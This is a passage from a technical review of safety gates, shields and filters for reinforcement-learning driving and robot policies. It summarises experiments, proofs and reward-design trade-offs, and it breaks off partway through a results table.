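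Allowing a small risk creates a new problem because risks accumulate over a drive. One of Heck and colleagues' examples works like a drive past three hazards, each with a 10% chance of a crash. The car can avoid the first two by taking a safer action, but not the third, so the lowest possible risk is 10%. A common design called a δ-shield compares the risk of each action with the lowest risk possible from that state. If the shield allows up to twice the minimum, it permits the risky action at the first hazard, because the total risk would be 19% if the car drove as safely as possible afterwards. It permits the risky action at the second hazard for the same reason. A car that takes both risky actions has a 27.1% chance of crashing, which exceeds a limit of 20%.

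Heck and colleagues also prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it. Suppose a car ends up on one of two roads with equal probability, each road offers a safe action and one that certainly causes a crash, and the limit on crash probability is 50%. A policy that crashes on only one road is within the limit, but a policy that crashes on both isn't. When a policy chooses the crashing action, the shield can't tell whether it would also crash on the other road, because it sees only one road per trip. If the shield blocks that action on either road, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. If it allows the action on both roads, a policy that chooses it on both will crash on every trip.

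A shield therefore has to make assumptions about how the policy would have acted in situations that did not arise. The optimistic version assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible. It adds up the extra risk taken so far and permits only the safest actions once the total reaches the limit. It never blocks a safe policy, but it can let an unsafe one through. The pessimistic version assumes the worst about those situations, which keeps the risk within the limit, but in experiments it permitted the same actions as a zero-risk shield.

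Heck and colleagues also built shields that start by allowing only the safest actions and become more permissive with experience. After each episode, a program checks the choices the policy asked for and adds each one that keeps the worst case across all permitted behaviour within the limit. It waits until the episode ends because changing the shield during an episode can allow unsafe policies. The weakness is that a permissive shield can require a very large record of past choices.

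These guarantees hold only in the model. If each hazard in the example really has a 15% chance of causing a crash, a drive with one risky action has a total risk of nearly 28%, although the shield calculated 19% and allowed it. A robust shield gives each probability a range and uses the worst value. With a range of 5% to 15%, it would block that drive. The guarantee then holds as long as the true probabilities are within their ranges, but the shield also blocks some drives whose true risk is acceptable. Neither kind of shield covers an event missing from the model, such as a load falling from a truck.

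### A highway policy with a mask

Yan and colleagues combined their mask with 11 Q-learning networks, which they call experts. One expert chooses from all four actions. If the mask rejects its choice, the gate uses an expert that lacks that action. If the mask rejects the second choice too, the gate uses an expert that has only the two remaining actions. If that expert's choice is also rejected, the gate takes the last action. Because every substitute comes from a similar network, the design is meant to avoid the jolts that occur when a car switches to a completely different controller.

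Tests in CARLA compared the system with several alternatives. The action-checking baseline runs a safety check on a single network's actions in order of estimated return. The Lagrangian baseline has no such check, but its training raises the penalty for unsafe behaviour until the policy meets a set limit. In a third baseline, a rule-based car-following controller overrides unsafe actions. The harder tests added drivers in the next lane who sometimes forced their way in front of the ego vehicle.

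| Share of episodes without a collision | Gated experts | Action checking | Lagrangian | Rule-based takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road | 100% | 100% | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| Taking an exit | 100% | 99.7% | 40.0% | 97.8% |
| Two-lane road, forced lane changes | 92.9% | 38.0% | 37.9% | 78.1% |
| Taking an exit, forced lane changes | 92.7% | 66.6% | 64.2% | 75.1% |

In ordinary two-lane traffic, simple action checking was as safe as the 11 experts. A large difference appeared only when other drivers were aggressive, and most of it seems to come from better hazard rules. Yan and colleagues' system treats a car close to the lane line as occupying both lanes, and it uses the gaps behind to decide which lane to finish a manoeuvre in. When they gave the action-checking baseline the same rules, its collision-free rate rose from 38.0% to 87.5%, leaving a gap of about five percentage points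 for the experts and the reward design together to explain. Removing the experts and their gate cut the full system's rate to 38.8%, so the policy needs some check on its actions.

The exit test also shows why collision rate alone is a poor measure of a gate. With the rule-based takeover, the car avoided collisions in 97.8% of episodes but took the exit in only 0.1%. It took the exit in 42.3% of episodes with action checking and 80.2% with the gated experts.

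The test conditions favoured the gate. The simulator supplied exact positions and speeds, so the gate did not have to detect anything. The ego vehicle's top speed was 10 m/s (36 km/h), and each episode lasted at most 40 seconds. The gated system still collided in about 7% of episodes on the two-lane road with forced lane changes, and in 13.4% on a road with more lanes. When a car cuts in at close range, several gaps can become unsafe at once, and the mask may have no safe action to allow.

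### When the gate can only brake

Bansal and colleagues studied a narrower problem, in which the learned system fails to detect an obstacle. Their gate has its own obstacle detector, which uses LiDAR (laser range measurements) and simple geometry instead of a neural network. The detector is certain to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. For an obstacle of a given height, the formula gives the distance at which detection is guaranteed, and therefore the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time.

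An earlier design, Perception Simplex, brakes to a full stop whenever this detector finds a critical obstacle that the learned system missed. It has no lane information, so it can brake for an object beside the car's path. Synergistic Simplex takes the lane markings from the learned system. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest.

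The learned system in the CARLA tests was TransFuser++. To imitate a missed detection, Bansal and colleagues recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination of system and scenario ten times.

| | TransFuser++ alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in lane: collisions per run | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in lane: routes finished | 0% | 0% | 0% |
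| Obstacle in next lane: collisions per run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in next lane: routes finished | 100% | 10% | 70% |

Both gates prevented every collision with the obstacle in the car's lane, but no car finished the route. This was partly because the test rules ended a run when emergency braking stopped the car, but neither gate had a way to get past the obstacle anyway. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the lane information prevented most of the unnecessary stops, though successful runs took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5. The tests included no other traffic, so they could not show whether a sudden stop would cause a rear-end collision.

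Unnecessary braking can also make a car less safe. Li and colleagues added an emergency brake to LMDrive, a driving model that takes written instructions and sensor data. The brake fired whenever the time to collision fell below two seconds. Across 16 CARLA routes, the average driving score fell from 32.49 to 22.02 and average route completion fell from 44.9% to 33.7%. The infraction score, where 1 means no infractions, fell from 0.754 to 0.658. False alarms made the car stop and restart repeatedly until the simulator classified it as blocked.

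The same study tested a monitor with the one-second minimum takeover described above. It looked for two faults: planning to go the wrong way before a junction and applying throttle without moving. It detected neither in 96 logged route runs, so the fallback never drove. But the software around the monitor always limited steering to 80% of its range and throttle to 90%. Adding the monitor cut the driving score from 40.45 to 35.74 on a version of LMDrive that received more detailed descriptions of nearby hazards.

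Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the steering limit, which would have cut short the sharp evasive manoeuvres that the better descriptions prompted. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test without the limit, and the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly. Without the detailed descriptions, the monitor raised the score by less than two points, well within the variation between runs. There is little evidence that the monitor helped. Its constant limits also acted as a second gate that intervened without detecting any hazard.

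### Giving the gate an alternative to braking

A car can get past an obstacle if the policy has time to plan again. Bansal and colleagues tested this in nuPlan with a different planner, because TransFuser++ can't take new constraints into account. The gate alerted the planner to the obstacle the planner had missed, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes. The successful runs depended on the planner changing lanes before the car reached the zone where the gate would brake.

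*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system in which a separate detector builds a representation of the scene and a rule-based verifier scores each of the policy's proposed paths on collisions, road boundaries, time to collision (TTC), lane keeping and progress. If every path fails, a vision-language model (VLM) chooses a manoeuvre from a fixed library that includes braking, creeping forward, passing to one side and reversing. The system generates paths for that manoeuvre, and the verifier checks them. If they all fail, the VLM receives the reasons and can choose again. It has at most three attempts before the car brakes.

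The main tests used Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of unusual situations such as animals crossing or blocked roads. The driving policy, SparseDriveV2, stayed unchanged while the researchers added one part of the system at a time:

| System | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With the verifier and better scene detection | 74.0% | 0.050 |
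| With recovery planning as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The verifier alone prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions but slightly reduced the success rate, because the car could only brake when its plans failed. Better detection improved both measures by finding hazards that the first version missed and removing false alarms. Recovery planning then got many more cars to their destinations, but it also caused almost three times as many collisions as the version that only braked, because moving past an obstacle is riskier than stopping behind it.

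The choice of manoeuvre mattered more than the number available. When the program picked manoeuvres at random, success fell to 73.0% and collisions rose to 0.210 per route, which was worse than with braking alone. Three VLM attempts without the verifier's reasons gave 77.3% success, compared with 83.4% with them.

*AutoAgent0* also compares the full system with six other gates around the same policy, on 160 routes. The policy alone succeeded on 63.8% of routes and the full system on 83.8%, but all six other gates did worse than the policy alone. A gate that braked according to RSS succeeded on 55.6%. Two gates used model predictive control, which plans a few seconds ahead and corrects the policy's path much as projection does. The one that could change only speed succeeded on 48.8% of routes, and the one that could also steer succeeded on 56.3%.

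The comparison probably understates what these gates can do, because each could replace the policy's plan only if its own plan scored higher on a measure that also rewards progress. In one scene with animals crossing the road, the RSS gate proposed braking, but the policy's plan scored higher and the car hit them. An RSS gate that could always override the policy would have braked earlier, though the car might also have completed fewer routes.

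The full three-part system helped weak policies much more than strong ones. It raised the success rate of an older policy, UniAD, from 32.0% to 69.0%, but that of BridgeDrive only from 85.0% to 90.3%. On the benchmark's familiar routes, BridgeDrive gained just 0.3 percentage points. The VLM takes seconds to respond, so a real car would have to be stationary or slowing safely while it waits.

### Too restrictive, or impossible to prove safe?

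A post on the forum LessWrong, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, presents RSS as a practical example of provably safe AI. It argues that if a car follows the rules, other road users will be responsible for any accident. In the debate that followed, critics objected that rules strict enough to guarantee safety would make normal driving impossible, and that any rules permitting it depend on assumptions about other people that nobody can prove.

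For example, RSS requires a car to be able to stop before it comes within half a metre of a pedestrian, but the proof assumes that pedestrians move in reasonable ways. The post's author accepted part of the criticism and added "modulo assumptions" to the title at a commenter's suggestion. *Certified Control* makes a related argument from engineering, that a classic runtime monitor cannot have all three properties a self-driving car needs from it.

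For gates that respond mainly by braking, the test results support the complaint that they are too restrictive. Perception Simplex stopped nine out of ten cars for an obstacle that wasn't in their way, and the two-second TTC brake made LMDrive worse on every reported measure. But a gate doesn't have to be this restrictive. Adding lane information raised completion from 10% to 70% in the same scenario without causing a collision, and *AutoAgent0* improved both safety and success over the policy alone.

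These improvements came at the expense of proof, however. Synergistic Simplex has a formal guarantee, but only for obstacles that are stationary or moving away, with working sensors and correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues calculate what happens if lane detection and obstacle detection in the learned system fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes unsafe driving directly, f₂ the same probability for the obstacle fault without a gate, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault also disables the gate. The probability of unsafe driving is then

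- f₁ with Perception Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no gate.

If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, these come to 20%, 56% and 92%. The newer gate is much better than none, but it protects much less than the older gate in this case. Bansal and colleagues treat the two faults as independent. In TransFuser++, however, one network produces both outputs from the same sensor data, so a single problem such as glare could plausibly cause both faults.

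*AutoAgent0*'s verifier applies fixed rules, but it relies on a learned detector to describe the scene and a VLM to choose the manoeuvre, and there is no proof that the system avoids collisions. Replacing the detector's output with exact information from the simulator raised the success rate from 83.4% to 90.3%, but the car still had 0.110 collisions per route, so detection errors explain only part of the remaining risk.

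A shield can avoid this dilemma if its risk limit is zero, the model is right, and some actions carry no risk. It is then both safe and as permissive as possible. In traffic, however, there is almost never an action with no risk, and Heck and colleagues proved that a shield cannot in general have both properties once the limit is above zero. None of the driving systems tested had both a proof covering moving traffic and a high rate of completed trips. A gate can still be worth having for a manufacturer without such a proof, as long as tests show that it prevents more harm than it causes.

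## Retraining the policy with the gate in place

Most of the gates in the previous section were added to policies that had been trained without them. Engineers can also train the policy with the gate in place, then either keep the gate in the vehicle or remove it before deployment.

### A policy that trained without its gate

Suppose a car is 10 metres behind a truck and closing at 5 m/s. A gate brakes at 6 m/s² whenever the time to collision (TTC) is two seconds or less. The policy learned to drive faster than the truck, so it proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² at every step. With ten steps a second, the drive continues like this:

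| Time | Gap | Closing speed | TTC | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.00 m | 5.0 m/s | 2.00 s | Brake (gate) |
| 0.1 s | 9.53 m | 4.4 m/s | 2.17 s | Accelerate (policy) |
| 0.2 s | 9.08 m | 4.6 m/s | 1.97 s | Brake (gate) |
| 0.3 s | 8.65 m | 4.0 m/s | 2.16 s | Accelerate (policy) |
| 0.4 s | 8.24 m | 4.2 m/s | 1.96 s | Brake (gate) |

The car alternates between hard braking and acceleration ten times a second. This is the chattering mentioned in the background section, and it continues as long as the truck is there because the policy's network is fixed after deployment. A gate that makes smaller corrections would soften the jolts, but the policy would still choose actions that exceed the limit.

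*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured how much this mismatch reduced performance on a small drone. In simulation, a PPO policy had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so accurate flying brought the drone up against the limits. The safety filter planned 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that left a safe plan available. The score measured how closely the drone followed the figure, with a maximum of 250.

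A policy trained without the filter scored 222.1 on its own and 200.2 with the filter active. A policy trained behind the filter scored 214.1 with it, and its motor commands varied less than half as much. A policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for leaving the permitted area scored 210.3 behind the same filter. The penalty therefore achieved nearly three-quarters of the improvement without filtered training, and the remaining difference is small compared with the spread between runs.

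On a real drone, the corresponding scores out of a maximum of 375 were 263.5 for the plain policy, 316.1 for filtered training and 311.7 for the violation penalty.

### What the learning algorithm stores

When a gate changes an action during training, the program has to decide which action to record. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The next state always follows from the executed action, and so does the task reward. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes four kinds of record:

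| Kind of record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Proposed action | Task reward |
| Proposed with penalty | Proposed action | Task reward minus a penalty if the gate intervened |
| Executed | Executed action | Task reward |
| Both | One record of each kind after an intervention | With the penalty for the proposed action, without it for the executed one |

PPO is an on-policy algorithm, which means that it learns from actions the current policy has just chosen. For each stored action a in state s, it computes the ratio

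π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

where π_old is the policy that collected the data and π_new is the policy after the update. It then raises this ratio for actions that turned out better than average. Suppose the policy brakes with probability 1% in some state and the gate brakes every time. If the program stored executed actions, the data would contain braking 100 times as often as the policy chose it, and the update would rest on a false picture of the policy. For PPO, the program should store the proposed action and treat the gate as part of the simulator.

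This may not teach the policy to propose the safe action itself. Suppose that in some state the policy proposes accelerating 90% of the time and braking 10% of the time, and the gate replaces acceleration with the same braking. Both proposals then bring the same return, so neither is better than average and the update doesn't favour braking. The policy can go on proposing acceleration in that state indefinitely, though it can still learn to avoid reaching the state if sudden braking reduces progress. Projection creates the same problem, since every proposal beyond the limit leads to the same executed action.

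A correction penalty breaks the tie. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract

α‖a_p − a‖²

from the reward, where a_p is the proposed action, a is the executed one and α sets the strength of the penalty. On a scale from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle), a proposal of 0.4 that the gate changes to −0.8 costs 1.44α. With α = 1, the return after proposing acceleration falls to R − 1.44, and the average over both proposals is R − 1.296. Braking is now 1.296 better than average and acceleration 0.144 worse, so PPO shifts probability towards braking. Because the penalty grows with the size of the correction, it also rewards proposals that are merely closer to safe. A fixed charge per intervention doesn't.

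Q-learning and SAC are off-policy algorithms, so they can learn from actions that another controller chose. When the gate brakes, the program can store the executed action as a valid example of what braking does. But if it stores only executed actions, unsafe proposals never appear in the data. The network then has to estimate their value from similar actions, and if the estimate is too high, the policy keeps proposing them. Also storing a record of the proposed action gives the network evidence about the proposal.

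With a mask, Q-learning needs one further change. Its target for the value of an action is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

and the maximum should cover only the actions that the mask permits in the next state s′. Otherwise a high guess for a blocked action would raise the value of every action that leads there.

### Early comparisons of masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared the three ways of changing an action on an inverted pendulum and a simulated drone restricted to a vertical plane. It tested five versions of common algorithms, including PPO, SAC and a form of Q-learning, with ten random seeds each. All the gated policies stayed safe throughout training, while the ungated ones still violated safety constraints after their learning had levelled off.

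On the drone task, replacement achieved the highest average reward and intervened least. It substituted a random safe action, which made the policy explore the whole range of safe actions, whereas projection concentrated exploration at the edge of that range. Actions at the edge often left few safe options at the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row could leave the drone with almost no room to manoeuvre. The mask for continuous actions required the safe actions to form a box centred on the full range, which ruled out many safe actions, and it gave mixed results.

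Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Storing the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement, especially with PPO. A random replacement usually differs more from the policy's own choice than a projected action does, which makes the mismatch in PPO's data worse.

Neither task resembles driving, and the two driving comparisons the same paper describes don't settle which method is best. Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that a policy learned adaptive cruise control slightly faster with masking than with projection. Wang (2022) found that a vehicle reached its goal less often with masking than with projection, possibly because the masked policy had only three actions.

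### A proof that filtering need not cost performance

In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not limit how well a policy can eventually perform, though researchers have often assumed that filters do. Their proof compares two decision processes.

The safety-critical process is the original problem with a strict condition. The policy must earn the highest possible return while the probability of ever entering the failure set is exactly zero. In the filtered process the policy may propose anything, but every proposal passes through the filter φ first. If P gives the probability of each next state and r the reward, the filtered versions are

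P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)),

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

A perfect filter meets two conditions in every state of the largest safe set, Ω*. Its output is always a safe action, and it leaves every safe proposal unchanged. Given such a filter, the theorem makes three claims:

1. **Safety.** The vehicle stays inside Ω* throughout training, whatever the policy proposes.
2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process.
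3. **Optimality.** If a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible, then the same policy, running behind the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy in the original process.

The safety claim holds because the vehicle starts inside Ω* and each executed action keeps it there. The convergence claim holds because a fixed filter produces fixed transition probabilities and bounded rewards, which makes the filtered process an ordinary decision process.

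For optimality, let V(s) be the best return from state s in the filtered process. It satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where E is the average over the next states that φ(s, a) can produce. As a runs through all possible proposals, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe actions. The filter never outputs an unsafe action, and every safe action appears because the filter leaves it unchanged. The maximum over all proposals therefore equals the maximum over safe actions in the original process. Both processes have the same equation for V, and because γ is less than 1, the equation has only one solution. The best returns are equal. A given policy also executes the same actions in both, so any shortfall carries over unchanged.

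The filter must be permissive because training cannot recover the return lost when it blocks safe actions. Suppose accelerating would bring a return of 5 but is unsafe, while coasting safely brings 3 and braking safely brings 1. If a perfect filter replaces only accelerating with braking, the policy can still earn 3 by coasting. If a stricter filter also replaces coasting with braking, the policy can earn only 1, whatever it proposes.

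Now suppose the perfect filter turns acceleration into coasting. The returns are 3, 3 and 1, so a policy that always proposes acceleration is optimal with the filter but unsafe without it. The theorem covers the policy only when it is paired with the filter.

The convergence claim also depends on the learning algorithm already having a convergence guarantee, as Q-learning with a table of values does. That guarantee carries over to the filtered process, but adding the filter doesn't provide one for a large driving network that had none.

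### Whether the assumptions hold in traffic

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, which requires Ω* to contain at least one state. Almost no action in traffic is certain to avoid a collision, so Ω* could be empty under a realistic model of other drivers. A designer can avoid this by assuming that other drivers behave within limits, but the proof then holds only while they do.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) allows a limited total risk, ε, instead of requiring certainty. It trains a task policy and a backup policy at the same time. The backup policy learns to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, counting late failures as much as early ones. The gate passes a proposed action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a threshold. The thresholds for all steps add up to no more than ε, which prevents the build-up of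 risk that affects δ-shields. The main guarantees apply to environments with a finite number of states.

Spreading a total risk of 1% evenly over a five-minute drive at ten steps a second gives each step a threshold of only about three in a million. The gate would have to estimate the backup policy's crash risk to that precision, and the learned risk scores described earlier are far less precise.

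The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts inside Ω*, which a simulator can arrange. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues drew random starting states until the filter could find a safe plan from one. With safe starts and filtered actions, the drone policy needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a score of 200. But with all their changes in place, each step took about five times as long to compute, so training could still take longer. In a slower, more detailed simulation of the drone, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step.

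Recorded traffic scenes may begin after a collision has become unavoidable, and retraining on hazardous scenarios may include such scenes on purpose. A real car can also leave Ω* during a drive if another driver does something the filter's model ruled out.

Finally, the rules of the process must not change. Rain lengthens braking distances, which breaks this assumption unless road grip is part of the state and the car can measure it. The gate must stay fixed too. If a software update changes it after training, the car runs a different gate from the one the policy trained with. The gate's output must also depend only on the current state and the proposed action. A fallback controller that keeps control for a second after a danger has passed breaks this condition unless the state includes its timer.

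### Tests on a simulated wheeled robot

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. Their robot is called "Car", but it has three wheels, two driven and one free-rolling, and moves around a walled square with no traffic. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a target without touching four pillars or the wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for moving fast along a circle inside the walls.

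The researchers couldn't compute a perfect filter even for this robot, because the exact method becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables and the robot's observations had 72 values in one task and 40 in the other. Instead, they trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether a state is safe, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter uses the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts it if the robot can come safely to a stop.

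Each method ran with five random seeds. Policies trained with the rollout-based filter had no violations during training in either task. The value-based filter let some through because its estimates were imperfect, but fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method. The unfiltered methods were ordinary SAC, with episodes that ended at a violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. Final returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. In the Circle task, the rollout-based filter also led to faster learning and a higher final return than SAC, probably because high speed near the walls would otherwise have caused many failed episodes.

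The experiment supports the theorem under favourable conditions. The rollout-based filter could predict the future with the simulator itself, and the obstacles never moved, so a stopped robot in that square stays safe forever, unlike a stopped car on a motorway. The count of zero violations covers only the task policy's training, which took 100,000 steps for the Goal task. It excludes the 2 million steps for which the fallback policy had already trained.

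### Learning the filter and the policy together

*FAITH* (October 2026) describes a method that needs neither a finished filter nor a model of the vehicle. One network, the safety critic, learns to predict the worst harm that will follow an action, and a backup policy learns to choose the action with the least predicted harm. A third network is the filter. It learns to minimise

‖a − a_p‖² + λ max(0, Q(s, a) + δ),

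where Q is the predicted harm, with positive values meaning a violation, δ is a safety margin and λ is a weight that rises during training. At first the filter mostly preserves the proposal, and later it puts safety first. If no action is safe, the same formula favours the least harmful one, a case that the theorem leaves out because it starts every episode inside Ω*. PPO trains the task policy on its proposed actions, and the filter stays fixed during each policy update.

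The method's own tests include a version of the Circle task. The results are averages over three runs:

| Version | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and policy trained together | 19.20 | 100% |
| Policy trained behind a finished filter | 18.46 | 100% |
| Policy trained without the filter's effects | 8.96 | 98.4% |
| Trained together, with a quarter of the maximum λ | 18.98 | 95.3% |

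Training the policy through the filter more than doubled the return. The gain was similar whether or not the filter was still learning, so it came from letting the policy adapt. Safety depended strongly on λ. In a simpler task, where a point moving along a line must stay within limits, cutting the maximum λ to a quarter of its value reduced the share of safe episodes from 100% to 0.01%.

With the learned filter, a simulated humanoid robot walking near areas reserved for people was safe in 99.95% of episodes and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. The share of safe episodes fell to 85.5% when each episode began with a push. The filter has no formal guarantee. None of the tests involved driving, and harm was measured by how far the robot entered the reserved area, so the results don't show whether a car would choose the less severe of two crashes.

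### Opponents that try to exploit the policy

Other road users respond to what a car does, and some take advantage of a cautious one. *Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026) extends the theorem to games between two players with opposing goals. If both players train behind perfect filters and reach an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing policy, then the filtered policies are also in equilibrium among all safe policies in the original game. The proof is by contradiction. If a player could do better with another safe policy, it could also have gained by using that policy in the filtered game, because the filter does not change safe actions.

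The result covers only opponents that also act safely, and an action counts as safe only if it is safe whatever the opponent does. In dense traffic, few actions would meet that definition.

The experiments used four-legged robots on a field 5.2 metres long. In the symmetric game each robot tried to reach the other's line first. In the asymmetric game one attacked and the other defended. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The comparison included policies that had trained without a filter, each tested with and without the filter at deployment:

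| Training method | Filter at deployment | Asymmetric: wins | Asymmetric: safe games | Symmetric: wins | Symmetric: safe games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | Yes | 77.5% | 87.9% | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Episode ends at a violation | No | 68.1% | 69.7% | 56.0% | 84.2% |
| Episode ends at a violation | Yes | 46.0% | 69.1% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Lagrangian penalty | No | 63.0% | 67.6% | 37.2% | 69.1% |
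| Lagrangian penalty | Yes | 49.5% | 75.7% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

In the asymmetric game, adding the filter only at deployment lowered the second-row policy's win rate by 22 percentage points without making its games any safer. In the symmetric game, doing so made every method safer and changed win rates by less than eight points in either direction. The harm from adding a filter after training therefore depends on the task, but no policy given the filter only at deployment came close to the win rate of the policy trained with it.

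That policy still violated a safety rule in about one game in ten because its filter was a learned approximation. Against a person, it succeeded in seven of ten trials in each role, while the best alternative succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender. With so few trials, differences of one or two games are weak evidence that one policy is better.

### Removing the gate after training

A manufacturer might want to train with a gate and then drive without it, for example because the gate is too slow for the car's computer. The drone experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues show the risk:

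| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy that scored best with the filter was almost useless without it, because it had come to rely on having its proposals corrected, as expected from the tie in the PPO update. Making the correction penalty ten times as strong removed this dependence on average and lowered the score with the filter by only 3.4 points, but the score without the filter varied much more between flights. A good score didn't mean the drone was safe, since every version left the permitted limits at least some of the time without the filter. Stronger penalties made this less frequent.

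*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) describes a method for training a policy that would run without a filter once trained. The method uses imitation learning, in which a network copies an expert controller, rather than reinforcement learning. After each imitation step, the program takes up to eight safety steps. In each safety step, the filter calculates the safe action nearest to the network's current output, and training moves the output towards that action. Alternating between imitation and safety steps avoids combining the two aims in one weighted sum.

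The test was simulated racing, with one car on an L-shaped track. An episode lasted up to 12 laps, or about a minute, and counted as a violation if the car strayed more than 0.55 metres from the centreline or turned more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction. The filter was off in all of these tests:

| Training | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
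| Imitation of an expert with a filter | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Imitation plus a safety penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating imitation and safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The violation rate depended on the number of safety steps and on whether the safe action was recalculated each time. It was 11.7% with a single safety step and 6.1% with several steps towards a fixed target.

Cao and Borrelli prove that, under certain conditions, their method brings the network's actions on the training states into the safe set, but they report that these conditions do not hold in racing. The filter corrected only 6% to 7.5% of the states used in the safety steps, and most of the resulting change in the network's output occurred in states that needed no correction.

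They traced the improvement to the training data instead. The network drove during training and the expert supplied the correct action for each state it reached, so driving more safely changed the states it learned from. A new network trained by imitation alone had a violation in 3.6% of episodes when its data came from a run with safety steps, compared with 30.6% when the data came from a run without them. Reinforcement learning also gathers data with the policy it is training, so a gate could plausibly help in the same way, but this experiment doesn't test that.

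At a violation rate of 1%, the car broke its limits about once every 1.7 hours, on a track with no other vehicles. Cao and Borrelli still consider a run-time filter a sensible fallback, because their guarantees cover only the states in the training data.

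## Reward weights and cost limits

The weights in a reward function determine how much crash risk is worth taking to make progress. A designer who sets the rewards for arriving, crashing and waiting therefore also sets an acceptable crash rate, often without calculating it.

### The crash rate a reward accepts

Suppose a car earns 10 points for arriving, loses 20 for crashing and gets nothing for standing still. If it crashes on a fraction p of its trips, the average return from driving is

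10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p.

The average score per trip is above zero when the crash probability p is below one third. A car that crashed on 30% of its trips would still average one point per trip, so driving would score better than staying parked.

If arriving earns S points and a crash loses C, driving and parking have the same expected score when the probability of a crash per trip is p = S/(S + C). Setting this break-even point at a chosen crash rate therefore requires a penalty of C = S(1/p − 1). With S = 10, a rate of one crash in 10,000 trips, or about one every nine years for a car that makes three trips a day, requires a penalty of 10 × 9,999 = 99,990 points.

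Training may well produce a safer car than the accepted crash rate suggests, because a policy that crashes less often scores higher if everything else is equal. But the reward can favour a riskier policy when driving more safely takes longer. In the example, crashing instead of arriving loses 30 points, so a manoeuvre that saves one point of delay raises the expected score if it adds less than 3.3 percentage points of crash risk.

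Discounting shrinks distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a 10-point reward for arriving in one minute is worth only about 0.02 points now. Designers therefore often reward progress at every step or penalize delay, which can mean that crashing scores better than waiting. If a broken-down truck blocks the road and each second of waiting loses 0.2 points, waiting 100 seconds loses 20 points, as much as a crash. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can then learn to drive into the obstacle.

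### Why a large penalty can stop the car

A penalty of 99,990 points creates a different problem early in training, when the policy still drives badly. If it crashes on 5% of its trips, driving has an average return of about −4,990, while standing still has a return of zero. The algorithm correctly learns that standing still is better at this skill level. But the policy gets no experience of traffic while the car is parked, so it may never become good enough for driving to have the higher return.

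Rare crashes also make learning erratic. If a policy crashes once in 10,000 trips, about 90% of 1,000-trip batches contain no crash. When a batch contains one, the penalty is ten times the reward from all the other trips combined.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the crash penalty gradually. In the example, a policy that crashes on 5% of trips still gains from driving if the penalty is below 190 points. The penalty can rise to almost 990 once the crash rate is 1%, and to almost 9,990 once it is 0.1%.

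Even a small penalty can stop the car if the reward contains nothing in favour of moving. Huang and colleagues retrained several published reward designs in CARLA for comparison with their own system. They tested each on ten routes and averaged the results over three training runs:

| What the reward contains | Average speed | Successful routes | Collisions per episode | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
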